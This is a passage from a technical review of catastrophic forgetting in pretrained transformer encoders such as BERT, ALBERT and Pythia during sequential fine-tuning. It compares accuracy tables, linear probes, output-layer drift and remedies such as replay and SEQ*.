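ALBERT, a "lite" BERT from 2019, was not among the eleven models with probe results. Each of BERT-base's twelve layers has its own weights, about 7 million per layer, while ALBERT has a single layer's weights and passes the text through that layer twelve times. ALBERT also has a smaller table of token vectors. BERT stores 768 numbers for each of its 30,000 tokens, or 23 million weights. ALBERT stores 128 numbers per token and a small matrix that expands them to 768, which takes about 4 million weights. In total, ALBERT has 11.8 million weights and BERT has 109.6 million. ALBERT's pretraining also replaces the next-sentence task with a harder one, judging the order of two consecutive stretches of text.

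Weight sharing saves storage but not computation, and in this study ALBERT took about as long to train as most of the others. Wu and colleagues report that it uses significantly less memory, whereas *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) reports memory use close to that of BERT and RoBERTa. They may be measuring different things, since training must store the intermediate vectors of all twelve steps whether or not the steps share weights.

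There is reason to expect more forgetting from shared layers. When BERT trains on a new task, its top layers can change a lot while the lower ones stay nearly the same, but in ALBERT any change to the shared weights alters all twelve layers. Sharing also seems to limit what the model can represent before any fine-tuning. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) found ALBERT significantly worse than BERT and RoBERTa at detecting a word that does not belong in its sentence, and attributed this to applying the same transformation at every layer.

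Separate layers do not prevent forgetting when tasks conflict directly, though. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) trained both designs from random weights on three small logic tasks in turn. Both fell to nearly 0% accuracy on the earlier tasks. Guessing would score about 50%, so the later tasks had probably taught the models to give the opposite answer. ALBERT did better on reasoning chains longer than those in training.

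### Accuracy after the last task

The table gives accuracy in per cent after plain sequential fine-tuning in the task-incremental setting, where the model chooses among ten classes.

| Model | Weights (millions) | CLINC150 | MAVEN | WebRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 11.8 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 14.7 |
| BERT | 109.6 | 51.2 | 31.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-2 | 124.5 | 32.1 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| RoBERTa | 124.7 | 50.8 | 26.9 | 23.9 |
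| XLNet | 116.8 | 36.5 | 24.8 | 22.8 |
| All tasks together, range over the five models | | 96.8–97.9 | 92.3–100.0 | 93.3–95.6 |

The appropriate baseline for these scores is a model that has mastered the last task and guesses on the rest. On CLINC150, such a model would get 100% on one task and 10% on the other fourteen, an average of 16%. ALBERT's 15.2% is therefore what one would expect if its output retained nothing from the earlier tasks. The baselines for MAVEN and WebRED are roughly 16% and 14%, although guessing can do somewhat better than 10% when classes are uneven. ALBERT is close to the baseline on all three data sets, and BERT is close to it on WebRED.

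If each model got the last CLINC150 task entirely right, accuracy on the fourteen earlier tasks was about 48% for BERT, 47% for RoBERTa, 32% for XLNet, 27% for GPT-2 and 9% for ALBERT.

The order of the models is the same on MAVEN, with smaller gaps. On WebRED, RoBERTa is first and BERT drops to fourth, eight points behind. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower scores on these two data sets to their uneven classes, and argue that imbalance hurts sequential training much more than ordinary training. The joint training results partly support this, since every model except ALBERT does better on MAVEN than on CLINC150 when trained on all the tasks at once. But the data sets also differ in the kind of classification and, for WebRED, in the number of tasks, so the effect of imbalance is hard to isolate. An unbalanced version of CLINC150, split into the same fifteen tasks, would have been a cleaner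 test.

The class-incremental results are even less informative about the models. A model that classified only the last task correctly would score 6.7% on CLINC150, about 6.3% on MAVEN and about 4.2% on WebRED. All five models score within 1.5 percentage points of these figures on MAVEN and WebRED. On CLINC150, only BERT (15.1%) and RoBERTa (14.9%) score well above 6.7%.

### Four remedies

Wu and colleagues then repeated the sequences with four methods for reducing forgetting.

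- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks and adds a penalty to the training objective for changing the important ones.
- Hard attention to the task (HAT) learns a mask for each task that selects the units it uses, and it protects those units from later training. The model needs the task label to choose a mask, so HAT cannot run in the class-incremental setting.
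- Replay uses stored examples, as in the 2019 experiment.
- Dark experience replay, in the version called DER++, also stores the model's output scores for each saved example and penalises later changes to them.

The next table averages task-incremental accuracy over the three data sets, with the final column averaging all five methods.

| Model | Plain | EWC | HAT | Replay | DER++ | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
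| ALBERT | 15.6 | 13.5 | 19.7 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 34.3 |
| BERT, as published | 32.7 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 63.9 | 69.5 | 45.0 |
| BERT, with one cell repaired | 32.7 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 76.5 | 69.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2 | 24.2 | 24.9 | 21.6 | 71.5 | 67.3 | 41.9 |
| RoBERTa | 33.8 | 27.7 | 30.2 | 75.3 | 69.0 | 47.2 |
| XLNet | 28.0 | 29.5 | 37.6 | 75.7 | 65.0 | 47.2 |

Replay improves accuracy more than any choice of model does. It raises ALBERT's accuracy on CLINC150 from 15.2% to 78.0%, and even the weakest model with replay beats the strongest without it by a wide margin.

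EWC did worse than no remedy in ten of the fifteen pairings of model and data set. RoBERTa lost the most, falling from 50.8% to 37.2% on CLINC150. The tutorial *Continual Learning of Large Language Model*, by Wu, Luo and colleagues, describes such penalties as lightweight but fragile when the data shift a lot, and warns that EWC's effect tends to diminish in large models. A diminishing effect could explain a score close to the one without EWC, but not RoBERTa's 13.6-point drop. Either the penalty interfered with learning new tasks or the scores vary a lot from run to run. The table gives no spread, so it is hard to tell which.

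For every model, DER++ was more accurate than plain replay on CLINC150 without task labels, but less accurate on MAVEN and WebRED. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that penalties work poorly with imbalanced classes, even when combined with replay.

### Does BERT come first?

The repaired cell is BERT's score on MAVEN with replay and the task label. The published figures are 39.74% with the label and 57.06% without it, which can't both be right. A correct class that scores highest among all 163 also scores highest among the ten in its own task, so the label can't lower accuracy. The 39.74% is probably a copying error, because the same figure appears for XLNet with HAT on MAVEN. For the other four models, the label adds 20 to 22 points on MAVEN with replay, and a similar gain would put BERT at about 77%.

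As published, BERT comes third in average accuracy, 2.2 points behind RoBERTa and XLNet. With the repair, it comes first by 0.3 points. This is consistent with the claim that BERT has the highest accuracy, but such a small lead is not a good reason to choose a model. The lead also depends on the method used against forgetting. Of the fifteen combinations of method and data set in the published table, BERT is best in seven, XLNet in six and RoBERTa in two. XLNet leads on all three data sets with HAT.

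The claim of "no obvious difference" between models holds for BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. GPT-2 is about five points behind them and ALBERT about thirteen. The models also differ more under plain fine-tuning, where their accuracies on CLINC150 span 36 points, than they do in the average over methods.

It is unclear whether layer sharing causes ALBERT's weakness, because ALBERT also has about a tenth as many weights as the other models. Among the BERTs of different sizes, the smallest models lost the most in the probe results, most likely because their vectors are short. That explanation doesn't apply to ALBERT, whose vectors have the full 768 numbers. BERT-mini would be a useful control because it has about as many weights as ALBERT, but in four separate layers.

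Wu and colleagues also compare forward transfer, which measures how much training on earlier tasks helps with a task the model hasn't reached yet. RoBERTa and GPT-2 had the lowest values, and Wu and colleagues infer that later training interfered most with these two models' representations. This seems doubtful because, before a model trains on a task, the class vectors for that task's ten classes have not been trained on any positive examples, so accuracy should be near chance however good the encoder is.

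### Why probes rank the models differently

GPT-2 and XLNet do much worse than BERT here under plain fine-tuning on CLINC150, yet both lost less than BERT-base when tested with new output layers. The simplest explanation is that observed accuracy also falls when representations move away from the old class vectors. A new output layer repairs this, but a task label doesn't prevent it. Davari (2022) argues in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* that a representation that allows fast recovery from a few old examples is as important as high accuracy.

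On this reading, GPT-2 and XLNet keep their classes apart but drift further from their output layers than BERT does. The replay results offer some support, since replay mostly realigns the encoder with the output layer, at least in BERT. Replay adds about 48 points to XLNet's accuracy and 47 to GPT-2's, compared with 44 for BERT (after the repair) and 41 for RoBERTa. It brings XLNet from well behind RoBERTa to level with it. Judging by the probe ranking, however, BERT should fall behind XLNet, and it doesn't.

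The training conditions differ too much for a firm answer. Fifteen or more tasks with little data each may cause problems for an encoder that five large tasks do not, and an encoder that does well over five tasks could still be the first to fail over fifteen. Each model's accuracy on a single task matters less, at least on CLINC150, where joint training brings all five models within about a point of each other. The most informative experiment would be to fit linear probes to the final encoders from these same runs.

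### Which layers of BERT lose old classes

Wu and colleagues did probe their models, though by a different method. They wanted to know whether BERT forgets because its internal vectors deteriorate or because the output layer is the bottleneck. For each layer *l* and class *c*, they averaged the vectors of the class's test texts into a prototype:

$$p_c^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_c|} \sum_{x \in D_c} h^{(l)}(x)$$

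Here *D_c* is the set of test texts in class *c*, and *h* is the vector that layer *l* produces for a text. They then assigned each test text to the class with the nearest prototype.

This avoids one weakness of a linear probe, which can learn a good deal from 115,000 labelled texts. But each text helps define the prototype of its own class and so pulls it closer, which inflates accuracy. With twenty test texts per class, as in CLINC150, the method would be right almost every time even if the vectors were random noise spread evenly over 768 dimensions. Real vectors vary mainly in far fewer directions, so the inflation should be far milder. It would be worst for rare classes, whose prototypes come from as few as three texts. High accuracy in a layer is therefore weak evidence that it has kept a class, while a clear drop is stronger evidence of a loss. Building the prototypes from training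 texts would have removed the problem.

According to AI-SCHOLAR's *Comparing Prior Learning Language Models In Continuous Learning*, a summary of the study, BERT loses old classes in both its middle and final layers, and replay reduces the loss in both, so the output layer is not the only source of forgetting. This is worse than the result from the five large collections, where the final vectors kept most of what fine-tuning had added and replay made little difference to the probes. The longer sequences may explain the difference. The result also depends on which classes compete, because if a text has to be closest to its own prototype out of all 150, the method also counts between-task forgetting.

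AI-SCHOLAR reports that ALBERT's hidden layers are more fragile than those of BERT and RoBERTa, possibly because ALBERT shares weights across layers. Replay improves the twelfth layer and the output layer in XLNet, but mainly the output layer in RoBERTa and GPT-2. In those two models, the damage that replay can repair seems to lie mostly where the encoder meets the classifier. This is consistent with both models' good probe scores on the five collections, and with the idea that GPT-2 does poorly under plain fine-tuning largely because its encoder and classifier are misaligned.

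Losses in the middle layers may not matter much if a class is still readable from another layer. Luo and colleagues probed their small transformers after every layer and, for this reason, reported only the best layer. Applied to BERT, that rule could show less forgetting than a layer-by-layer map. Much larger models may deteriorate in similar places. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that, in ten open-weight language models, representations collapse in the middle and deep feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, while attention heads in the early layers become less focused. Those models generate text and were trained on different tasks, so the resemblance to BERT is only suggestive. The prototypes also measure only the classes learned during the sequence, whereas *Investigating Forgetting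 in Pre-Trained Representations Through Continual Learning* (2023) tests whether general knowledge of grammar survives.

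## Fifteen intent-classification tasks: what was learned and what was there before

Wu and colleagues did not fit linear probes to the encoders from their CLINC150 runs. Zheng and colleagues, who also trained on CLINC150 in fifteen tasks, probed BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia (a family of GPT-style models) before the first task and after the last. On CLINC150 the two scores are almost the same, so the encoder had very little to forget.

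### One probe for all 150 intents

Each task has about 1,000 training texts, and the model makes five passes over them. The learning rate is 0.00001 for the encoder and 0.001 for the output layer. The test is class-incremental. The text is represented by the CLS vector in BERT and by the last token's vector in GPT-2 and Pythia.

Under plain sequential fine-tuning, the observed accuracy of the GPT-style models falls from about 98% after the first task to about 10% after the fifteenth, not far above the 6.7% a model would score by getting only the last task right. Probe accuracy rises a little during the first task and then hardly changes.

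Zheng and colleagues trained one linear layer on the texts of all fifteen tasks together to pick one of 150 intents. This is a stricter test than the probe Tao and colleagues used, which chose only among the classes of a single task, because between-task forgetting would have lowered the layer's accuracy.

They also compared four kinds of probe, and the plain linear layer did best. The nearest-prototype method did worst because the text vectors of all the pretrained models they examined lie in a narrow cone, so the class averages are nearly alike. Wu and colleagues' layer-by-layer map of BERT relied on prototypes, so it may show more damage than a linear probe would.

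### The same probe before the first task

The table gives probe accuracy in per cent at three points. For the last column, Zheng and colleagues trained the whole model on the first task and then froze the encoder, so the encoder never learned from the later tasks. FewRel is a relation-extraction set with 80 relations in eight tasks. OntoNotes5 and I2B2 are for named-entity recognition, which marks items such as names and dates in a text. Their scores are F1, which combines the share of entities a model finds with the share of its finds that are right.

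| Model | Data set | Before any task | After the whole sequence | Encoder frozen after the first task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | CLINC150 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| Pythia-410M | FewRel | 52.2 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2 base | CLINC150 | 83.7 | 85.3 | 86.8 |
| GPT-2 large | CLINC150 | 92.0 | 93.9 | 94.2 |
| BERT-base | OntoNotes5 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| BERT-base | I2B2 | 58.2 | 73.4 | 75.1 |

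For Pythia-410M on CLINC150, linear-probe accuracy is 91.05% before any task and 91.08% after all fifteen, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. The pretrained model already separated the 150 intents, and sequential fine-tuning added nothing that a linear probe can detect. The high final score is therefore no evidence that the encoder retains what it learned from the fifteen tasks, but it does show that the training did no net damage to an ability that came from pretraining.

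FewRel looks like a better test because probe accuracy rises by 25 points over the sequence, which leaves something to lose. But an encoder trained on only the first ten relations ends at 77.5% on all eighty. Either the other seven tasks taught the encoder nothing that a probe can detect, or the gain from each was lost by the end. Final scores alone can't distinguish the two, but Hess and colleagues found the second pattern in image networks by leaving a task out of the sequence. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the gain to a general adaptation to the kind of task. That is plausible, since pretraining doesn't specifically train a model to encode the relation between two named entities in its last vector.

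A little task-specific ability may have survived on FewRel. Probe accuracy reached 81.5% with LAMOL, a method in which the model generates training examples of old tasks before it learns a new one. That was four points higher than after plain fine-tuning. On CLINC150, LAMOL and related methods left probe accuracy between 90.9% and 91.4%, although their observed accuracies ranged from 22% to 43%. The methods therefore changed little on CLINC150 besides how well the output layer matched the encoder.

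The entity-recognition results for BERT-base are the clearest sign of loss in the encoder. The version frozen after the first task beats the one that kept training by 2.1 points on OntoNotes5 and 1.7 on I2B2, with a spread of about one point between runs. BERT therefore lost slightly more than it gained from continued training. This loss is tiny compared with the collapse in the output, where observed F1 ends at 4.4 and 5.3 on the two datasets.

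On the sentence-level tasks, BERT's probe accuracy holds up when the model trains with an ordinary linear output layer, but drops substantially with a cosine output layer, which scores classes by the angle between vectors and ignores their lengths. BERT-base and BERT-large do not differ significantly. This is weak evidence against an advantage of size, because the data set requires the encoder to learn little that is new, so better retention in the larger model would be hard to detect.

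General adaptation may also account for part of the 82% average retained share on the five large collections. But those tasks are about a hundred times larger than the ones in CLINC150, so the encoder may well have learned more that was specific to each.

### Starting from random weights

Zheng and colleagues repeated the sequence from Pythia checkpoints at six stages of pretraining: random weights, then 16, 128, 1,000, 10,000 and 143,000 steps. Before fine-tuning, probe accuracy falls over the first 128 steps of pretraining and rises later. In the two smallest models, it falls again between 10,000 and 143,000 steps. Sequential fine-tuning improves probe accuracy from nearly all of these starting points.

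Even models that start from random weights reach a high probe accuracy on CLINC150, but pretraining makes a considerable difference on FewRel. Zheng and colleagues conclude that resistance to forgetting comes partly from pretraining and partly from the transformer architecture.

The conclusion about architecture seems too strong. A short request to a digital assistant often contains a word that reveals the intent, such as "balance" or "weather". A transformer with random weights scrambles the word vectors but does not erase them, and a linear probe with 15,000 labelled texts can learn to pick out these words. The high score from random weights may therefore reflect how easy the data set is more than how transformers learn. Zheng and colleagues also tested no other kind of network on the sequence, so they can't tell whether a recurrent network would have done worse.

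### Class vectors out of position

If the encoder still separates the intents, the loss of more than 80 points in observed accuracy must come from elsewhere, and Zheng and colleagues trace it to the output layer. They first checked whether the class vectors of new tasks had grown longer than the old ones, which would raise the scores of new classes. The new vectors were not longer, and in BERT-large they were shorter, so the remaining explanation is the direction of the class vectors.

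Simple arithmetic shows why old class vectors might turn away from their own texts. Suppose the model trains on a new text with vector *v*, and *c* is an old class, which must be the wrong answer. With step size η and plain gradient descent, the update to the old class vector is

$$w_c \leftarrow w_c - \eta \, P(c \mid \text{text}) \, v$$

For an old text with vector *u*, the score of class *c* then changes by −η *P*(*c*) (*v* · *u*). The vectors of all texts point in nearly the same direction, so *v* · *u* is large and positive even when the two texts are unrelated. Each new example therefore lowers the old classes' scores for old texts as well as new ones.

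To measure the displacement, Zheng and colleagues defined a "moving distance". They record the cosine between each of a task's class vectors *w* and the average vector μ of each of the 150 classes, once when the model finishes the task and again later in the sequence. The moving distance is the average absolute change:

$$\text{MD} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\cos\left(w_n^{\text{later}}, \mu_m^{\text{later}}\right) - \cos\left(w_n^{\text{first}}, \mu_m^{\text{first}}\right)\right|$$

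On CLINC150, *M* is 150 and *N* is 10. A value of zero means the class vectors have kept their angles to all the class averages. In Pythia-410M and BERT-large, the output layer's class vectors moved much further than those of probes fitted at the same points in the sequence. Zheng and colleagues infer that later training pushes the old class vectors away from their best positions.

The measure can't establish that by itself, because both vectors in each cosine are free to change. If the encoder rotates all its vectors by some rotation *R*, then

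$$\cos(w, R\mu) = \cos(R^{-1}w, \mu)$$

so the result is the same as if the encoder had stood still and the class vectors had turned the opposite way. The comparison with probes doesn't help either. Zheng and colleagues refit the probe each time, so it follows the encoder wherever it goes.

### Which side moved

The study's extra runs with a frozen encoder are more informative. The class averages can't move in these runs, so the whole moving distance comes from the class vectors. That distance was larger than when the encoder was free to train, so class vectors can evidently drift a long way even when the encoder doesn't change.

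The other result comes from runs in which Zheng and colleagues froze either side or both. The table shows the observed accuracy (in per cent) of Pythia-410M after the whole sequence, with a cosine output layer and no stored examples. Banking77 contains 77 intents from questions to a bank.

| Frozen part | CLINC150 | Banking77 | FewRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| Encoder | 6.1 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
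| Old class vectors | 64.3 | 44.9 | 33.5 |
| Both | 62.7 | 44.1 | 33.6 |

Freezing the old class vectors restored a great deal of accuracy, while freezing only the encoder restored none. Once the vectors were frozen, it hardly mattered whether the encoder kept training. Most of the forgetting in these runs therefore came from changes to the old class vectors.

Results for BERT-base on CLINC150 are similar, although the runs allowed one stored example per class, which makes them harder to interpret. Accuracy was 78.1% when the old class vectors were fixed and the encoder kept training, and 45.0% when both were frozen from the start. The encoder needed some training to be useful, and its later changes did not ruin its match with the old class vectors.

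This disagrees with Tao and colleagues' account, in which the vectors of old texts rotate away while the class vectors stay almost still. The training settings may explain much of the difference. Zheng and colleagues trained the output layer at a hundred times the encoder's learning rate and gave each task only a thousand texts, which favours movement of the class vectors. The encoder has far more time to move when a task has 115,000 texts, which would fit the 13.6 points that BERT-base lost in Mehta and colleagues' runs, where the old output layers stayed fixed. Both kinds of movement probably occur, in proportions that depend on task length and the two learning rates.

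Measurements on an image network show that an encoder's vectors can turn a long way without losing the old classes altogether. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) trained an 18-layer image network from random weights on ten tasks in turn. Between the time the network had just learned the first task and the end of the sequence, the main directions of that task's vectors turned by 79 degrees on average. Observed accuracy on the task was zero by then, but probe accuracy had only fallen from 61.6% to 46.8%.

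The reported 76% retention overstates how much the network remembered, because there is no probe score from before it learned the task. At the end, a probe on the network's first block of layers scored 66.7%, higher than the 54.8% the whole network had reached when it learned the task. A probe can apparently do much of the task using simple visual features that the network could also have learned from the other nine tasks.

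### A brief warm-up, then freezing

Based on this diagnosis, Zheng and colleagues propose a fix called SEQ*. It trains the whole model on the first task for one to three passes, then freezes the encoder. It also freezes each task's class vectors when that task ends, so each new task trains only its own. If no old examples are available, the output layer scores classes by cosine similarity, so that longer vectors don't give new classes higher scores. An optional step creates the class vectors for all future tasks at the start and includes them in the first task's training, which requires knowing the number of tasks in advance.

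With all these steps, Pythia-410M reaches 84.5% on CLINC150, compared with 9.3% for plain sequential fine-tuning (an appendix table lists 12.3% for the plain run). Without the optional step, it reaches 76.0%. On FewRel, the score rises from 13.4% to 62.0%. Each new CLINC150 task adds 10,240 trainable weights (ten class vectors of 1,024 numbers each). Training on the whole sequence takes 24 minutes, compared with 68 to 199 minutes for the rival methods.

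SEQ* still scores about 7 points below the probes on CLINC150 and 15 below on FewRel. A probe trains on all the classes at once and can fit their vectors relative to one another, whereas SEQ* fixes the old class vectors before training on the new classes.

The recipe's accuracy also depends on the output layer and the encoder. With a linear output layer instead of a cosine one, Pythia-410M gets 27.2% on CLINC150. GPT-2 base reaches only 10.2% with the full recipe because its training loss hardly fell with a cosine output layer, although a probe on the same frozen encoder scores 86.8%. GPT-2 large reaches 87.9% with the full recipe. BERT-base with one stored example per class gets 69.3% on CLINC150, less than the 78.1% from freezing the old class vectors alone. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* found that freezing most of BERT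 in other ways also reduces forgetting on a sequence of GLUE tasks.

Freezing works best if pretraining has already separated the classes. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, reran SEQ* on six newer generative models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. On CLINC150, SEQ* scored 87.8% to 93.1%, compared with 39.0% to 68.6% for plain fine-tuning. It scored only 53% to 67% on TACRED, a relation-extraction set with many near-duplicate relations in different tasks, such as a person's city of residence and city of death. Kim and Choi's own method trains the whole network but limits changes along the directions that earlier tasks used. On average, it scored 17.5 points higher than SEQ* on TACRED and about the same on CLINC150.

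### Old abilities out of reach

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, returned to the question of whether a forgotten ability is destroyed or only disconnected from the output. They compared three kinds of measure on most of the same data sets, with BERT, RoBERTa, Pythia and newer generative models. Observed accuracy on old tasks collapsed, while probe accuracy stayed nearly constant. Measures that use no trained classifier, such as whether the vectors fall into clusters that match the classes, gave results between the two.

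Their results extend the before-and-after control to more models. After the first task, training BERT or RoBERTa on a new task raised probe accuracy on that task by less than five points on average, so the probe had little to lose. On the measures without a classifier, a small loss was again a large part of the gain. In Llama-3.2-1B, a generative model with about a billion weights, the separation of the Banking77 classes fell by 3.7 points after later tasks, while observed accuracy fell by more than 82. But training on a task had improved the separation by only 6.1 points, so the encoder lost more than half of what it had gained. (The two averages cover slightly different tasks, so the proportion is approximate.)

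Kim and colleagues then froze three generative models after the sequence and retrained only the layer that turns vectors into words, using each old task's own data before testing that task. Average accuracy rose from 11.1% to 74.7%, against 96.4% for a model trained on all the tasks together, so retraining closed only about three quarters of the gap. With replay or distillation during the sequence, it closed 96% to 99%.

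The remaining quarter is unevenly spread. On TACRED almost nothing was missing, while on FewRel all three models stayed about 44 points short of joint training. Their accuracy on FewRel was therefore at most 56%, yet the probes of Zheng and colleagues reached 77% there with Pythia-410M, one of the three models. The retrained model may recover less because it has to write out the relation's name, while a probe only has to pick a class. The encoder also had the most to learn on FewRel in the before-and-after control, so a real loss should show up there.

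A head-swapping experiment by Kim and Choi shows better than the moving distance how much of the forgetting comes from the encoder and how much from the output layer. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on TACRED with their method protecting the encoder, the output layer or both. After five tasks, they applied each run's output layer to the other runs' encoder vectors and scored the combinations on the first four tasks. With only the encoder protected, the model scored 23.8%. The same vectors scored 61.8% with the output layer from the fully protected run, and the fully protected model scored 80.4%. Most of the loss thus came from the output layer, and the rest came from changes in the encoder's vectors.

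In the same setting, the model lost 80 to 82 points of accuracy on the four earlier tasks when it learned the fifth with all protection switched off. A new probe still separated the old classes nearly as well as in the protected run, but the probe from the protected run failed when applied unchanged. The information about the old classes was still present, but in a form that neither the old output nor the old probe could use.

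The misalignment was simple. In the run that protected only the encoder, a correction along a single direction of the vector space closed 95% of the gap to a newly fitted probe. The correction was fitted on data from the old classes, so it can't be used to repair the model without that data.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, offer a reason why one direction might suffice. They study facts instead of classes, with each fact stored under a key vector of the form

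$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where μ is a direction that all keys share, *e* is specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. If training on a new fact produces the error δ, the internal vector of every old fact moves by roughly −αδ. When the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, their errors agree, and the old vectors all shift the same way. The model then favours the new answers everywhere, although the old facts keep their positions relative to one another. The updates that push old class vectors away from their texts follow similar arithmetic, with the nearly common direction of all text vectors in the role of μ.

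In a small transformer trained on invented biographies, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered while the model trained only on new facts, and then slowly declined. Palit and colleagues attribute the recovery to the normalization step, which keeps vectors at a fixed length. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, a large common shift obscures the differences between them, so further training reverses the shift. Subtracting the shift from the old facts' scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

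They also tested OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model. It recovered its old facts without help when the new facts paired invented people with random attributes, but not when they were about real products, whose names hint at their manufacturers. With the products, the shared shift keeps helping with the new facts, so training does not push the model to undo it. Removing the largest single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing.

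The slow decline is a real loss. Luo and colleagues found that internal representations decay long after the outputs have changed, and they tested how this decay affects relearning. When they returned French to the training data of their English–French model before the decay began, the model recovered its French immediately. After the decay began, it relearned French much less readily. In their artificial-grammar models, a penalty that pulled the weights towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the decay without changing how fast the outputs adapted.

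Palit and colleagues attribute the slow loss to changes specific to each fact, which accumulate as new keys happen to overlap with old ones. Luo and colleagues attribute it to random noise in the weight updates. Neither group trained a BERT-style encoder, so it is unclear whether BERT-base's two-point loss on entity recognition is the start of a similar decay.

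## Loss of general language knowledge in BERT, DistilBERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa

The fifteen CLINC150 tasks kept using an ability the encoders had learned in pretraining, so later training was unlikely to damage it. Encoders also learn abilities in pretraining that topic and star-rating tasks hardly need, such as telling whether the subject of a sentence is singular or linking a city to its country. An encoder could lose these and still keep every fine-tuned task, and the retained share would not measure the loss because it counts only what fine-tuning added.

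Luo, Yang and colleagues looked for this kind of loss in *Investigating Forgetting in Pre-Trained Representations Through Continual Learning* (2023). (This is not the Luo group that measured two timescales of forgetting.) They trained four base-sized encoders on sequences of four or six tasks and gave them the task label at test time. The tasks included Yahoo, Yelp and MNLI, which also appeared in earlier experiments, as well as CoLA, QNLI and QQP. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English, in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP whether two Quora questions mean the same thing.

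The models were trained on each task for up to ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.00003. The training sets were probably small, since BERT trained on MNLI alone reached only 74.1% accuracy, ten points below the usual figure for BERT-base.

### New tasks, grammar and meaning

The first measure is called generality destruction (GD). Despite the name, it concerns how well the model learns new tasks:

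$$\text{GD} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{m=2}^{N}\left(R^{*}_{m} - R_{m,m}\right)$$

Here *R* with subscript *m,m* is the accuracy on task *m* just after training on it, and *R\** is the accuracy of the same pretrained model trained on that task alone. A GD of 1 means that accuracy on tasks after the first is, on average, one point lower than it would have been without the earlier training. The formula doesn't include accuracy on old tasks.

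The other two measures use probes. After each task, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on its last layer for each of seven language tests. Four count as syntactic:

- whether two neighbouring words have changed places
- how deep the sentence's grammatical tree is
- whether the subject is singular or plural
- whether the object is singular or plural

The three semantic tests cover the tense of the main verb, whether two joined clauses have swapped places, and whether two sentences are paraphrases. Syntactic forgetting (SynF) is the average proportional drop in probe accuracy:

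$$\text{SynF} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{s \in P}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\frac{S^{*}_{s} - S_{m,s}}{S^{*}_{s}}$$

*P* is the set of syntactic tests, *S\** is the probe accuracy on the pretrained encoder before fine-tuning, and *S* with subscript *m,s* is the accuracy on test *s* after *m* tasks. Semantic forgetting (SemF) is the same average over the semantic tests.

Suppose a probe scores 80% on the pretrained encoder and 72%, 68%, 64% and 76% after four tasks in turn. The drops are 10%, 15%, 20% and 5% of the original score, so the average drop is 12.5%, although the final encoder has lost only 5%. This average also doesn't correct for guessing. If the test has two equally common answers, guessing scores 50%, so a fall from 80% to 64% removes more than half of the score above chance but counts as a 20% drop.

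The probing method comes from *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022), which found that three well-chosen probe scores could predict a model's fine-tuned accuracy on GLUE tasks, with errors 40% to 80% smaller than those of predictions from random numbers. But 20 of the 25 models were copies that the researchers had deliberately damaged by training on scrambled text, so the link may be weaker among intact models. The paper also classes subject and object number as semantic. The distinction between syntactic and semantic probes seems to matter little, since SynF and SemF have a correlation of 0.97 in the 2023 results.

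### BERT is the exception

The first table gives GD in percentage points.

| Order | Tasks | BERT | DistilBERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yahoo, Yelp, MNLI, CoLA | 0.67 | 1.61 | 3.12 | 1.79 |
| 2 | CoLA, MNLI, Yelp, Yahoo | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Yelp, Yahoo, CoLA, MNLI | 0.92 | 1.41 | 2.95 | 0.85 |
| 4 | QQP, Yahoo, CoLA, MNLI, Yelp, QNLI | 0.73 | 0.96 | 3.29 | 1.00 |
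| 5 | QNLI, Yelp, MNLI, CoLA, Yahoo, QQP | 0.61 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 0.88 |
| 6 | MNLI, Yahoo, QNLI, QQP, Yelp, CoLA | 0.66 | 0.80 | 2.84 | 1.43 |

The second gives SynF in per cent, with SemF in brackets.

| Order | BERT | DistilBERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 (0.7) | 18.8 (10.0) | 19.7 (10.5) | 20.0 (11.3) |
| 2 | 3.0 (−1.0) | 15.7 (9.3) | 12.0 (7.4) | 17.6 (8.4) |
| 3 | 5.3 (1.5) | 18.3 (11.1) | 20.7 (10.4) | 18.0 (9.7) |
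| 4 | 5.6 (1.8) | 16.3 (8.9) | 21.8 (13.0) | 17.8 (10.5) |
| 5 | 4.7 (0.7) | 19.3 (10.0) | 17.1 (11.8) | 17.2 (8.7) |
| 6 | 5.7 (0.9) | 13.2 (9.0) | 19.3 (10.8) | 19.9 (9.9) |

BERT loses about 5% on the syntactic tests and almost nothing on the semantic ones. DistilBERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa lose 17% to 18% on the syntactic tests and about 10% on the semantic ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues call ALBERT the most fragile model, which is true for learning new tasks, but its syntactic loss averaged over the six task orders is 18.4%, the same as RoBERTa's.

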